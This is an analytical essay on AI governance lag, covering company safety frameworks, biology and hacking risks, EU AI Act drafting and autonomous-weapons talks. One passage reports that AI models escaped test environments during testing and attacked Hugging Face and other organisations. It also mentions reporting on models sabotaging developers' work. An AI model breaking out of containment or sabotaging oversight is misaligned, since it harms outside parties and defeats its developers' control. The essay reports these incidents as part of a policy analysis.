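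Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on any single task either. The difference was closest to significant for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. But people with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

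The whole trial had only nine successes, so the main result is compatible with AI being useless or with it more than doubling a beginner's chances. To get a better estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered beforehand.

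Both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as their most helpful source, and the group with AI thought less of the AI by the end than in the second week. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required working out a particular genetic sequence.

This surprised anyone who had followed the written tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about problems in their own specialties (METR, 2026). AI seems to help beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems and found that AI helped them substantially. About nine in ten participants said the models' safeguards had given them little difficulty.

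The precautions of May and July 2025 may have been unnecessary at the time, but the companies could not have known that. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4, and by then there were better models. Anthropic, which had supported an extensive laboratory trial, complained of the same delay that month. This is a less familiar form of the pacing problem, in which the technology moved faster than the experiments as well as the legislation. A company that waited for proof would always have replaced the model by the time the proof arrived.

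### Revising the frameworks

Companies revised their frameworks several times as their models approached the thresholds. The table lists the changes that matter most here.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to act on its own now leads to more tests instead of automatic safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer one of the tracked risks |
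| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The promise to pause is gone |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the April revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps three categories, including biology, and drops persuasion, which is easy to defend because propagandists had achieved so little with ChatGPT. It also adds a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That clause is harder to defend, because the requirements would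 matter most during a race between companies.

The timing of Anthropic's change in May 2025 looks bad because it came eight days before the company first had to meet the security standard. Anthropic argued that biological misuse would most likely involve many users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023. Because Anthropic edited the standard so soon before it applied, the company had not really fixed it in advance.

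The biology threshold that models came closest to has hardly changed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still refers to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, although it now leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and specifies a serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold is difficult to compare with its 2025 version because it now covers smaller groups but seems to require a more capable model. In 2025 it concerned substantial help for a state weapons programme with moderate resources, whereas it now concerns a model that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists on a well-funded team.

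The clearest loosening concerned AI research. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be confident of that. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. The July version of the new policy sets the threshold at either a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. However, the old threshold mainly required Anthropic to explain the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, and Anthropic now publishes reports on that risk anyway.

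Most of the argument has been about the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for abandoning it: thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards.

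Supporters of the change can point out that no existing protection got weaker. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but also confirms that the pause commitment is gone. An Anthropic board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast, according to Semafor, and the company preferred more flexible responses.

Critics reply that the purpose of a commitment made in advance is to bind the company when it later wants to back out. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close outside observers of the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The 2023 policy supports the critics on one point. It said that risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose a catastrophic risk, citing a race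 to the bottom, whereas the 2026 policy treats competitors' behaviour as a reason not to stop.

The critics have the stronger argument about the pause, but "worthless" goes too far. Anthropic kept its biological safeguards in the rewrite, even though they cost it money and annoyed some customers. It dropped the promise to pause, which could have stopped the business. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it announced a delay in training its next model, but nobody outside the company can make it pause.

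Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it admits that this mostly failed. It writes that federal action on AI safety is "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". This counts against the simple claim that scrutiny follows capability, since the company announced that it might have reached a threshold and Congress did very little.

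### Claude Mythos and the autumn attacks

The frameworks were less prepared for hacking. Anthropic's first policy mentioned cyber threats and promised to consult experts on them, but its list of later changes records several thresholds for weapons and AI research and none for hacking. OpenAI did have a hacking threshold, and in July 2025 it found that ChatGPT agent was below it because the agent could not complete an attack on a simulated company network, even with hints. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

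Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software first. A head start for defenders is valuable because a program that finds flaws helps attackers as much as defenders.

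OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-2 in 2019, and critics had called it hype. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI examined whether this was also true of Mythos, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting one, or writing code that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos was a real advance at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's caution was therefore better justified than OpenAI's in 2019, but on the same trend other models would have reached that level by about November.

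The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, compared with nine for GPT-2. On 9 June Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

No statute required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Before April 2026, governments had the Seoul commitments, and public institutes in Britain and the United States tested models by agreement with the companies. California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but those laws let each developer decide how much hacking ability is too much. The European Commission had rules for general-purpose models but could not enforce them until August.

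On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported. Both warnings were addressed to possible victims and placed no new duty on AI developers.

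According to the British agency, many of the attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, which suggests that holding back one model could have only a limited effect. In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, so keeping a new capability from the public gives defenders roughly half a year.

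Defenders have to spend that time repairing software, which is itself risky. The Associated Press reported in November that organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on such repairs. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the British agency had seen nothing new in how they worked. It said ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

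## The EU AI Act and autonomous weapons

EU governments began drafting rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission could not enforce such rules until August 2026. Diplomats began meeting even earlier, in 2014, to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated. By the end of 2026, they had not agreed on any binding rules.

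### Did ChatGPT force general-purpose models into the law?

According to the usual account, ChatGPT surprised the EU's legislators, and they had to add general-purpose models to a nearly finished law. Verfassungsblog published a version of this account in December 2023, and Aspen Digital also describes policymakers suddenly having to fit these models into a framework designed for narrow uses.

The claim that scrutiny comes only after capability fairly describes the first proposal for the EU AI Act. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021 and sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The draft banned a few uses, put heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and left most others alone. A model without a particular purpose had no obvious place in this scheme. OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 eleven months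 earlier, so the Commission could have known that such models were coming.

The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, noticed the gap within seven months. Its *Progress report* (2021), dated 22 November, announced a new title on general-purpose AI, intended to exempt the developers. Releasing such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the law, according to the wording in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose. If a small firm had built a recruitment tool on GPT-3, that firm would have had to comply, rather than OpenAI. OpenAI dropped its waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021.

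This arrangement was a problem because the small firm could not have inspected GPT-3's training data or changed how the model worked. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the meetings of the Council of the EU, circulated a draft that moved many of the duties to the developer. The draft, the Council's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), required anyone offering a general-purpose system that could serve a high-risk use to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it worked and make it accurate and secure. It expressly covered pre-trained models that customers would adapt themselves.

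It also had two large gaps. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, however many people used their models. It also let a developer avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had good reason to expect customers to ignore those instructions.

OpenAI responded to these drafts in September 2022 by sending EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* magazine later reported. The next version, drafted under the Czech presidency, was softer. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) would still apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact and issued a further legal act explaining how.

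The member states' ambassadors agreed to this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release. The adoption date alone could make the Council's rules look like a quick response to ChatGPT.

| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose AI | Against ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None | 19 months before |
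| November 2021 | First Council draft | A title exempting it | 12 months before |
| May 2022 | French draft | Several high-risk requirements, with exceptions | 6 months before |
| November 2022 | Council position, as agreed by ambassadors | Some high-risk requirements, details postponed | 12 days before |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on the models themselves | 6 months after |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties on all such models, and more on the largest | 12 months after |

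### What changed after November 2022

The European Parliament, which must approve EU laws along with the Council, had not yet settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. It voted on 14 June 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the result the first draft to take full account of new systems like ChatGPT.

The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note for the final negotiations, explains how the Council's position differed from Parliament's. The Council wanted to regulate systems that might end up in a high-risk use. Parliament wanted to regulate "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build, before anyone had put them to use. It also wrote the duties into the law instead of leaving them for the Commission to work out. One duty was to publish a summary of the copyrighted material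 used to train a generative model.

Some of the largest governments then resisted. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that, a week before the deal, France, Germany and Italy did not support the compromise on foundation models. France's position seems inconsistent with the draft it had circulated 18 months earlier, but it was chairing the Council then and was supposed to broker agreement, so the draft may never have reflected what France wanted. Its industry had also changed since May 2022, when hardly any European company would have had to carry these duties. In April 2023 three French researchers founded Mistral, a company that develops large language models, and a former French digital minister was advising it. This is an early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, in which the industry that objects to control is only a few months old.

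The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

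The law presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change this threshold.

Ten days before the deal, the draft had set the limit at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order that October, and had added a second test of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the draft's limit would probably have covered no model on the market, while the lower limit of 10^25 covered GPT-4, the best-known model. The model behind the original ChatGPT, the product that is supposed to have prompted these rules, probably took less than 10^25 and so would have fallen outside the strictest of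 them.

The Council had put general-purpose AI into the AI Act a year before ChatGPT, so the usual account is wrong about how it got there. But the account is right that ChatGPT made a large difference. Without ChatGPT, the law would probably have required the Commission to decide later which requirements should apply, and the Council's position included nothing about systemic risk or a compute threshold.

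Gstrein and colleagues argue that the Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. The rules for systemic risk fit this description because they apply to capabilities that nobody has built yet. The drafting history fits it less well, because legislators first exempted general-purpose models and then postponed the details of regulating them while they could only read about such models. They wrote firm duties after about 100 million people had used one.

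### Drafted first, applied last

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The bans, including the one on scraping faces from the internet, applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the code of practice that explains how to comply with those duties came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission's guidelines followed on 18 July, which gave developers only 15 days to read them before the duties applied.

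Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They depend on technical standards that specify, for example, how to test whether hiring software is accurate enough, and the European standards bodies were late in writing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. A note by the Council of the EU (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating several other parts of the same amendment in mid-April, including new prohibitions such as the ban on nudification apps.

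The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, the *National Law Review* reported that month.

The high-risk rules were the core of the Commission's proposal in April 2021, so companies will have had more than six and a half years' notice before the first of them apply. The rules for general-purpose models were added after the proposal but began to apply sooner, in 2025.

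The high-risk rules may have been delayed partly because legislators lost interest in hiring software after ChatGPT appeared. These rules are also harder to apply than the ones for general-purpose models. Only a few dozen companies train large general-purpose models, and most of them could take part in writing one code of practice. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies and products as different as exam-marking software and medical devices. Delaying them leaves job applicants without the rules' protection while employers continue to use hiring software.

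### The first test of the Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, restrict their products and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. An early case for it to consider was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

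The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

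Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The disagreement is over an exemption for research, which the Council added in November 2021 in the same draft that first mentioned general-purpose AI. The exemption survived in a revised form, and the final Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market.

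The exemption made sense for the AI of 2021. A program that sorts job applications harms nobody until an employer uses it, and the EU had no reason to burden university laboratories. The drafters assumed that a system stays in the laboratory until somebody decides to release it. That assumption is unsafe for an agent that can break out of a test environment, and the exemption then protects the developer when the model has been tested least.

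The draft of November 2023 required developers to deal with systemic risks from selling or using a model, and the negotiators added risks from its development to the final text. The Commission could therefore treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg. If that argument succeeds, one word added late in the negotiations will have mattered more than several years of work on the exemption. Otherwise, the Act will have regulated these models without covering the first serious incidents that came to the Commission's attention.

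### Two documents in one week

The Council's drafts also excluded military AI from the Act, and so does the final law. Anyone wanting binding international rules for AI weapons had to seek them through arms control, where the discussion had started much earlier.

On 19 November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with a law clinic at Harvard. It called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before any army had them, and noted that some experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years. The report argued that a machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or judge whether an attack's military gain would justify the harm to civilians. It also raised the question of whom a court could punish when the machine made a mistake.

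Two days later the US Defense Department issued a directive on the same subject. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve the most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It did not ban anything or specify how much judgment was appropriate.

The directive is binding and came years before the first reported use of the weapons Human Rights Watch had in mind. But it binds only the department that wrote it, which can rewrite it at any time. The AI companies' safety frameworks have the same limits. When the department revised the directive in January 2023, it kept the phrase about human judgement.

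Some weapons had been selecting targets on their own for decades by then. Since 1980 the US Navy has had guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's command. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Human Rights Watch was mostly concerned about machines that would attack people where civilians might also be present. This makes it difficult to date the capability and has made it difficult to agree on what to ban.

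### Twelve years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons at a four-day meeting in May 2014. They set up a formal group of experts, which began work in 2017, and in 2019 they endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles.

In 2023 the treaty's members gave the expert group three years to draft the elements of an agreement. As Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains, the experts had to do this "without prejudging its nature", so they could draft what an agreement might contain but not decide whether it would be legally binding. The members' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegates skipped the general debate.

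Most governments wanted to go faster. In September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. That autumn, 156 states voted for a UN resolution urging the group to finish. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones a year earlier to hunt down retreating soldiers. It identified the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as a weapon able to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. If they did choose their own targets, the capability arrived a little over seven years after *Losing Humanity*, much sooner than the experts had expected.

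The war in Ukraine then gave both sides a strong reason to want autonomy. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal as the drone nears its target. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last few hundred metres by itself. Such a drone needs only a further software change to choose the target as well. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that one Ukrainian drone had already chosen its own targets on a small scale, according to the drone's developers.

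Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) treats the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine as established. But armies do not have to reveal whether a drone was operating autonomously when it struck, and the wreckage seldom shows it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have used autonomous drones for strikes in selected cases but have not yet introduced them widely.

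The experts agreed on their report in September 2026, and the treaty's members met in November to decide how to act on it. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some of the formal meetings. When the talks ended early on 21 November, the members had agreed to develop rules by 2028 but left open whether these will be binding.

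Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country and six others had proposed formal negotiations, told reporters, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." This is the usual account of the pacing problem. But diplomats had a head start of nearly six years on the drones in Libya, and slowness alone doesn't explain why they achieved so little.

### The laser that armies gave up

The members of the same convention, who also needed consensus, banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995. Protocol IV prohibits countries from using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness or supplying them to anyone else. It came into force in 1998. No army is known to have used such a weapon in battle before the ban.

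By 1995, however, a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyesight from up to three kilometres away, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could attach to a rifle. Of the three steps of a capability threshold, the ban came after the research demonstration, at about the time the weapon went on sale, and before mass use.

The campaign to ban blinding lasers lasted about as long as many that fail. Sweden raised the issue in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings from 1989 to 1991, where eye doctors described what the weapons would do. The United States opposed a ban until 1995. Human Rights Watch then published details of the American laser programmes, and members of Congress and veterans' groups objected to them. On 1 September 1995, the Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and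 states agreed to a ban within six weeks.

Blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons, partly because the ban was narrow. The protocol allows the lasers that armies rely on to measure distances and guide bombs, even if they blind somebody by accident. It also permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A government could sign without losing any equipment it was already using.

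Blinding lasers were also not very useful. An army that can hit a soldier's eye with a laser can usually shoot the soldier, and cheap lasers in enemy hands would have threatened American pilots more than most. But autonomy helps a drone reach its target despite enemy jamming, and a government that gave it up would expect its opponents to keep it.

The third difference is that a blinding laser is a particular device, while autonomy is a feature that programmers can add to many devices. Two drones with identical hardware may run different software, so an inspector would have trouble telling whether either broke a treaty. The difficulty of inspection matters less than it may seem, because Protocol IV has no inspections either. Governments were willing to trust each other to comply because none of them badly wanted blinding lasers.

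The consensus rule was the same in 1995 as in 2026, so it cannot be the main reason for the different results. It gives a reluctant military power a veto, but the United States stopped wanting to use its veto on lasers. Negotiating elsewhere would remove the veto, but the military powers would still be reluctant. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in 1997 and got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several of Russia's neighbours have left since 2025.

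A narrower ban might have better prospects. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. This would still allow the navy's missile defences, just as Protocol IV still allowed laser range-finders. But the drones in Ukraine attack soldiers as well as vehicles, so even this ban would deprive armies of something they value.

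### What the early start secured

The EU benefited from starting early mainly because its AI law was already in progress when ChatGPT appeared. The EU took 31 months to get from the Commission's proposal to the final deal, and the duties for general-purpose models applied 20 months later. At the same pace, a law proposed the day after ChatGPT's release would have imposed those duties in early 2027 instead of August 2025. The early drafts mattered less, since Parliament and the final negotiators rewrote most of what the Council had agreed about these models.

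Early attention to autonomous weapons achieved much less. The Pentagon has had a review procedure since 2012, and diplomats have a draft text that they took most of a decade to begin. Campaigners persuaded most governments to support a treaty, but not those whose armies are most likely to use the weapons. In 2012 those governments had little invested in autonomy and could have given it up easily, but they could not agree on what it was. They now have a much clearer idea, partly because they have seen the drones in Ukraine. If the talks produce binding rules in 2028 and armies still haven't widely introduced such drones, the rules will have come before mass use but about eight years after the first reported attack.

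## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons six years before the first reported attack with one and still have no treaty. Illinois legislators restricted face scans because a fingerprint company had gone bankrupt, and their law later cost Facebook $650 million. The results vary too much for any single case to show whether scrutiny usually follows capability.

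The table compares eight cases. A rule's date is the year it took effect. The other dates are the earliest known, and a longer search might find earlier ones. Many early rules protected only some of the people at risk, so the table has separate columns for the first rule of any kind and the first rule on the harm that people have complained about most.

| Case | Demonstration | Availability | Mass use | Early writing | Organised attention | First suit | First rule of any kind | First rule on the main harm |
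|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | 2014 | 2019 | 2019 | 2012 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2025 |
| Deepfakes | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 | 1996 | 1996 | 2024 | 1996 | 2019 |
| Copying for training | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2016 | 2016 | 2022 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Automated propaganda | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2018 | 2017 | None | 2019 | 2019 |
| Attachment to chatbots | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 1976 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
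| Help with biological weapons | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | 2022 | 2021 | None | 2025 | 2025 |
| Hacking by AI agents | 2026 | 2026 | Not yet | 2018 | 2017 | None | 2025 | 2025 |
| Weapons that choose human targets | 2020 | 2020 | Not yet | 2012 | 2012 | None | 2012 | None |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. Face search here means identifying a stranger from a photograph, so the first lawsuits are those against Clearview in 2020, not the 2015 suits over Facebook's name suggestions. Clearview's availability and mass use have the same date because its first customers could already search for anyone whose picture was in its database. The three text-generator cases start with GPT-3 because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use. The mass-use date for deepfakes relies on visitor numbers from a lawsuit, so it is less independent of scrutiny than it should be. Nobody has confirmed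 that the drones used in Libya in 2020 chose their own targets.

The next table counts the cases in which each kind of scrutiny came before each step. It leaves out biological weapons, which have no capability date. Only five of the other cases have reached mass use.

| Scrutiny | Before demonstration | Before availability | Before mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early writing | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
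| Organised attention | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| First suit | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| First rule of any kind | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| First rule on the main harm | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 5 |

The strong form of the claim clearly fails, since organised attention began before general availability in six of the seven cases. The weak form survives because the date of first attention doesn't show how much came before or after availability. A single Senate hearing in 1996 puts the first attention to deepfakes 22 years before FakeApp, but states passed 87% of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later.

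Within a single case, the answer can change from yes to no depending on which step counts as the threshold. The deepfake laws of 2019 came three years after the research demonstration and one year after general availability, but five years before mass use. The first suit over a generative model came two years after the GPT-3 paper, but two months before ChatGPT reached 100 million users.

The choice of rule matters even more. The law on face search came 11 years before the technology was available if the Illinois Act counts, and six years after if only the EU's ban on scraping does. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), which models the cost of late regulation, puts the lag of the EU AI Act at about 610 days, from ChatGPT's release to the day the Act came into force. Counting from the GPT-3 paper would make the lag more than four years, and counting to the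 day the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models would add another two.

### Early rules and older harms

In most of the early cases, legislators were reacting to an older, cruder version of the harm. Illinois acted after the bankruptcy of a company that held customers' fingerprints, Congress in 1996 was responding to pictures that people altered by hand, and California passed its bot law in response to Russian accounts in the 2016 election. When the AI version of each harm arrived, the existing rules happened to fit it roughly.

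Hacking is different because the EU wrote a general duty to deal with systemic risks, so it didn't need to predict which one would come first. That duty took effect ten months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until two months after the release.

Counting only new rules makes the law look slower than it was, because old statutes gave some of the quickest protection. American regulators, for example, took 18 days to apply a 1991 law to the fake Biden calls. But the table's 1996 entry for deepfakes makes Congress look more successful than it was. The Supreme Court struck down most of that Act, and only its ban on altered pictures of real children matters here. The 2012 entry for weapons is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite, and 12 years of talks have added no binding rule.

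If the pacing problem were the main cause of delay, lags should lengthen as the technology accelerates. The lag from availability to the first rule on the main harm was six years for face search, one for deepfakes, four for training data and three for chatbots, which shows no trend. Collingridge's account fits the cases slightly better, since copyright owners had a familiar complaint and sued within about a year. But sexual humiliation is also a familiar harm, and most states still waited to act until schoolgirls were among the victims.

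### Why the courts and regulators wait

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots, proposes measuring observational lag by how long reports take to arrive and institutional lag by how long institutions take to respond. With Clearview, most of the delay was observational, because people sued soon after they learned that the company existed. With deepfakes, the delay was institutional, because a journalist reported on the first videos within weeks but Congress took more than seven years to ban publishing such videos.

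Courts add their own delay because they need an injured party and a live dispute. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for removing authors' names from articles it used for training. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case because the sites had shown no concrete injury, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reports. The sites also argued that ChatGPT might reproduce their articles in future, but McMahon considered this too speculative given the vast amount of training data and the lack of examples, according to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024).

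ChatGPT had been in mass use for almost two years by then, so neither capability nor use was enough for a court to hear these publishers' claims. In every case the first suit came after the AI system was available, but this is weak evidence that scrutiny arrives only after capability thresholds are crossed, because courts would probably have dismissed most suits filed earlier.

The delay isn't inevitable. Illinois's biometric law lets people sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, and lawmakers can also avoid the delay by regulating risk directly. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds it unsurprising that American and European lawmakers both turned to risk regulation, because AI's harms arguably strain the traditional liability model.

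Lawyers also want a defendant who can pay, but that doesn't fully explain which companies get sued. People sued Clearview even though, according to the mediator in the class actions, it couldn't have paid a multi-million-dollar judgment and might have run out of money before the end of a trial (Fortune, 2024). The ACLU sued in May 2020, four months after the exposé, and obtained a restriction on Clearview's business.

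The class-action lawyers wanted money but agreed to take shares instead. The judge who first approved that settlement valued the 23% stake at $51.75 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). The claimants would have gained most if the company they were suing had prospered. A defendant's wealth seems to have less effect on whether anyone sues than on how many people sue and for how much.

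Regulators often lack evidence until people are using a technology. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes this pattern in cars and aviation, where accidents exposed weaknesses that nobody had identified. In 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, which helped shift attention from preventing collisions to making manufacturers build cars that protect people in a crash. Lupo adds that an accident can reveal how a technology works when trade secrets have kept that hidden.

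In the chatbot case, the best evidence of emotional dependence was OpenAI's own data, which it published almost three years after ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty for governments and universities, which struggle to produce evidence about AI's risks in time. But Anthropic and OpenAI switched on their biological safeguards without proof that they were needed, so a shortage of evidence doesn't always prevent action.

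Companies can also delay scrutiny by disclosing little before a release, as Clearview did by selling quietly to the police. OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-2 before releasing it, and got plenty of criticism and several outside studies, but no lawsuit or statute. Early disclosure gives researchers something to study, but it doesn't produce an injured party who could sue.

### What gets a legislator's attention

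Legislators can act without a plaintiff, so their delays need another explanation. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems that people want solved, solutions that specialists are already developing, and the political mood. A law becomes likely when someone joins the three, and the chance to do so is usually brief. A focusing event, which draws attention to a problem, can create that chance.

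Kingdon used the term "focusing event" broadly, to cover a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, would keep only disasters. He defines focusing events as rare, harmful events that affect a particular community and become known to officials and the public at the same time.

Whether the release of ChatGPT counts as a focusing event depends largely on the definition. It wouldn't under Birkland's, because the release harmed no particular community. Under Kingdon's, it could qualify in two ways, as a symbol of what AI could do and as something members of Congress could try themselves. The second would help explain why the number of witnesses at AI hearings jumped in 2023, a year without an AI disaster.

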